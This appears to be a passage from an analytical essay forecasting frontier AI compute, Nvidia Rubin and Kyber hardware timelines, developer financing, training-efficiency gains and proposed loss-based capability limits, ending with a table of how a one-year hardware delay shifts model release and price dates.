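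Anthropic has a better chance of meeting the schedule, since it has already committed to rent about 15 gigawatts by 2028, close to Nesov's 17. Nvidia's growth forecast is a reason for some caution, though. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company expects to grow by about 75 percent in fiscal 2028. In Nesov's projection, the capacity that each developer adds in a year roughly triples between 2026 and 2027. Both forecasts can be right only if the two developers take a much larger share of Nvidia's output or get much of their capacity from Google's and Amazon's chips.

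### The reported delay to Nvidia's Kyber racks

Rubin appears to be on time. Cloud companies brought it into production in about a month, half the time the GB200 generation took, according to Kerravala. Nvidia sold $20 billion worth of Rubin systems in the first quarter, nearly a fifth of its reported $107.6 billion in datacenter revenue. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, that is about three quarters of a gigawatt across all customers. If Nesov is right that a company needs 12 to 18 months to get enough of a new system, flagship models that depend on Rubin should appear between late 2027 and spring 2028.

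Kyber's schedule is less certain. The rack should link 144 Rubin Ultra chips, twice as many as today's racks. On July 6, 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber was more than 12 months late and would not arrive until 2028, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. The problem is a circuit board that replaces more than 20,000 copper cables by joining the computing trays directly to the switches. To make it, manufacturers have to press three 26-layer boards together. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that Nvidia had planned a stopgap that set two ordinary racks back to back, but dropped it after customers objected.

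Nvidia denied the delay and said its plans had not changed (Levi Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A week later Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin hardware but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November the company still planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. These plans are compatible with SemiAnalysis' account because Nvidia can put Rubin Ultra chips into the older type of rack, which SemiAnalysis expects to sell in much larger numbers.

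SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies and kept the two-die version, which has about half the performance. If each die has as much memory as Nesov assumed, an ordinary rack of these chips would have about 28 terabytes, and four racks in a line could serve a model of about 110 trillion parameters. Even a Kyber rack would have only half the memory Nesov projected, which would lower its limit to about 220 trillion parameters, slightly less than the 2028 model needs. If both reports are right, memory will still be the limit on model size in 2028 for companies that rely on Nvidia.

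Such a company could train a less sparse model. By Nesov's formulas, the 2028 budget at a sparsity of 8 suits a model with about 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total, which would fit in four ordinary Rubin racks. But the lower sparsity would make training about half as efficient, so the model would be weaker. It would also cost more to run, about $40 and $200 by Nesov's method, because it would have more active parameters.

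SemiAnalysis thinks AMD's MI500X and Google's TPU v8i could overtake Rubin Ultra in the number of chips that work as one system. Google already has an advantage, because about 1,200 linked Ironwood chips, less than a seventh of a full pod, have enough memory for a 240-trillion-parameter model and its users' caches. Anthropic would also gain, because its five-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom starts in 2027. Amazon would need a much larger design to benefit, because its Trainium 2 systems have only 6 terabytes of memory each, too little for models of this size. OpenAI has the most to lose because it has relied most on Nvidia.

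Nvidia might lose little from the rumored delay to its Kyber racks. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites supply-chain sources in Taiwan who doubt that a delay would change the company's chip plans or its hold on the market. Customers who can't buy Kyber racks would presumably buy ordinary racks, which are good enough for every model now on sale.

### Can the companies pay for it?

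At Nesov's figure of $12 billion a year per gigawatt, 40 gigawatts would cost one developer $480 billion a year. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, the cost would be $960 billion a year, about nine times their combined annual revenue rate of $105 billion in August 2026. If their revenue doubled every year, it would reach that level in late 2029. The projection therefore allows for slower growth than in 2026, as long as growth never stalls for long.

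Investors are still funding datacenters. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that the industry's capital spending would rise from slightly over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028, and Nvidia raised its growth outlook in November. But the large cloud companies were on course to spend more than their operations earned, and a developer's contracts for 2029 are worth little if the landlord can't borrow. A financing failure would probably reduce the figures for later years but leave those for 2027 mostly intact, because builders have already started work on the 2027 sites.

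### A jump in training efficiency

Better training methods could make the projection obsolete without any change in construction. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, measured on its own code, which was not in their training data. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token had been rising by about 2 percent a year and is now rising by 17 percent.

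In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks the chart mostly shows OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described its base model of around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all of that research to the larger stock of computing it had by then. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the steep part of the curve should soon flatten. This explanation fits the dates well, and less than ten months of data is too little to rule it out.

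Smaller companies have also found large savings in training compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a base model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the training operations and cost about $0.5 million to train on GB200 chips. A tenfold saving at a leading company would give a model trained on the 2026 budget most of what Nesov expects from the 2028 budget. That model would also be no larger than the models of 2026, so today's racks could serve it. But the leading companies may already use many of the same methods, in which case they have less to gain than a comparison with open models suggests.

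Serving software affects price more than ability. OpenAI measured two improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its serving software, which together cut the cost of a token by about 30 percent. Two more rounds of that size would halve the cost, a slightly larger reduction than Nesov expects from replacing GB200 racks with Rubin.

### Agreed limits on capability

The leading companies could also choose to stop before the hardware makes them. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the idea, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. (Pretraining loss is the same measure as log-perplexity.)

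Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and offered to work on shared measures, but he sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of them. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

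A limit on computing power would be easier to apply to datacenters, but it would miss efficiency gains like Magic's. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

If the companies agreed on a limit but kept building datacenters, the next level of ability would arrive later and the current level would get cheaper sooner, since more racks would be available for the same models. Reinforcement learning could reduce that benefit, because it also uses the racks that are best for serving large models to customers.

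### What a one-year slip would do

The table applies price declines of five- to tenfold a year to Nesov's estimate and dates the 2028 model to mid-2028. The last column assumes that all new hardware arrives a year late.

| Event | On schedule | One year late |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of late 2026's best models costs $1 and $5 | October 2027 to February 2028 | December 2027 to May 2028 |
| Flagship models that need Rubin racks | Late 2027 to spring 2028 | Late 2028 to spring 2029 |
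| 2028 model goes on sale at $33 and $165 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Its ability costs $8 and $40 | February to May 2029 | February to May 2030 |
| Its ability costs $1 and $5 | January to September 2030 | January to September 2031 |
| Model with 1.4 quadrillion parameters | 2031 | 2032 |

The first row moves by only two or three months. Hardware performance per dollar improves 49 percent a year, so a year without hardware improvement would reduce that year's fall in prices from fivefold to 3.4-fold, or from tenfold to 6.7-fold. The remaining fall would come from software improvements on machines that companies already have.

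The dates in the later rows move back by up to a year. That applies to model size, and the delay in ability could be shorter, because researchers would keep improving their methods and a smaller model might reach the 2028 level before the late hardware arrived. A delay to Kyber alone would have even less effect, because companies with Google's chips could keep to the schedule, and those that rely on Nvidia could sell the less sparse model in 2028 and wait until 2029 for the larger one.
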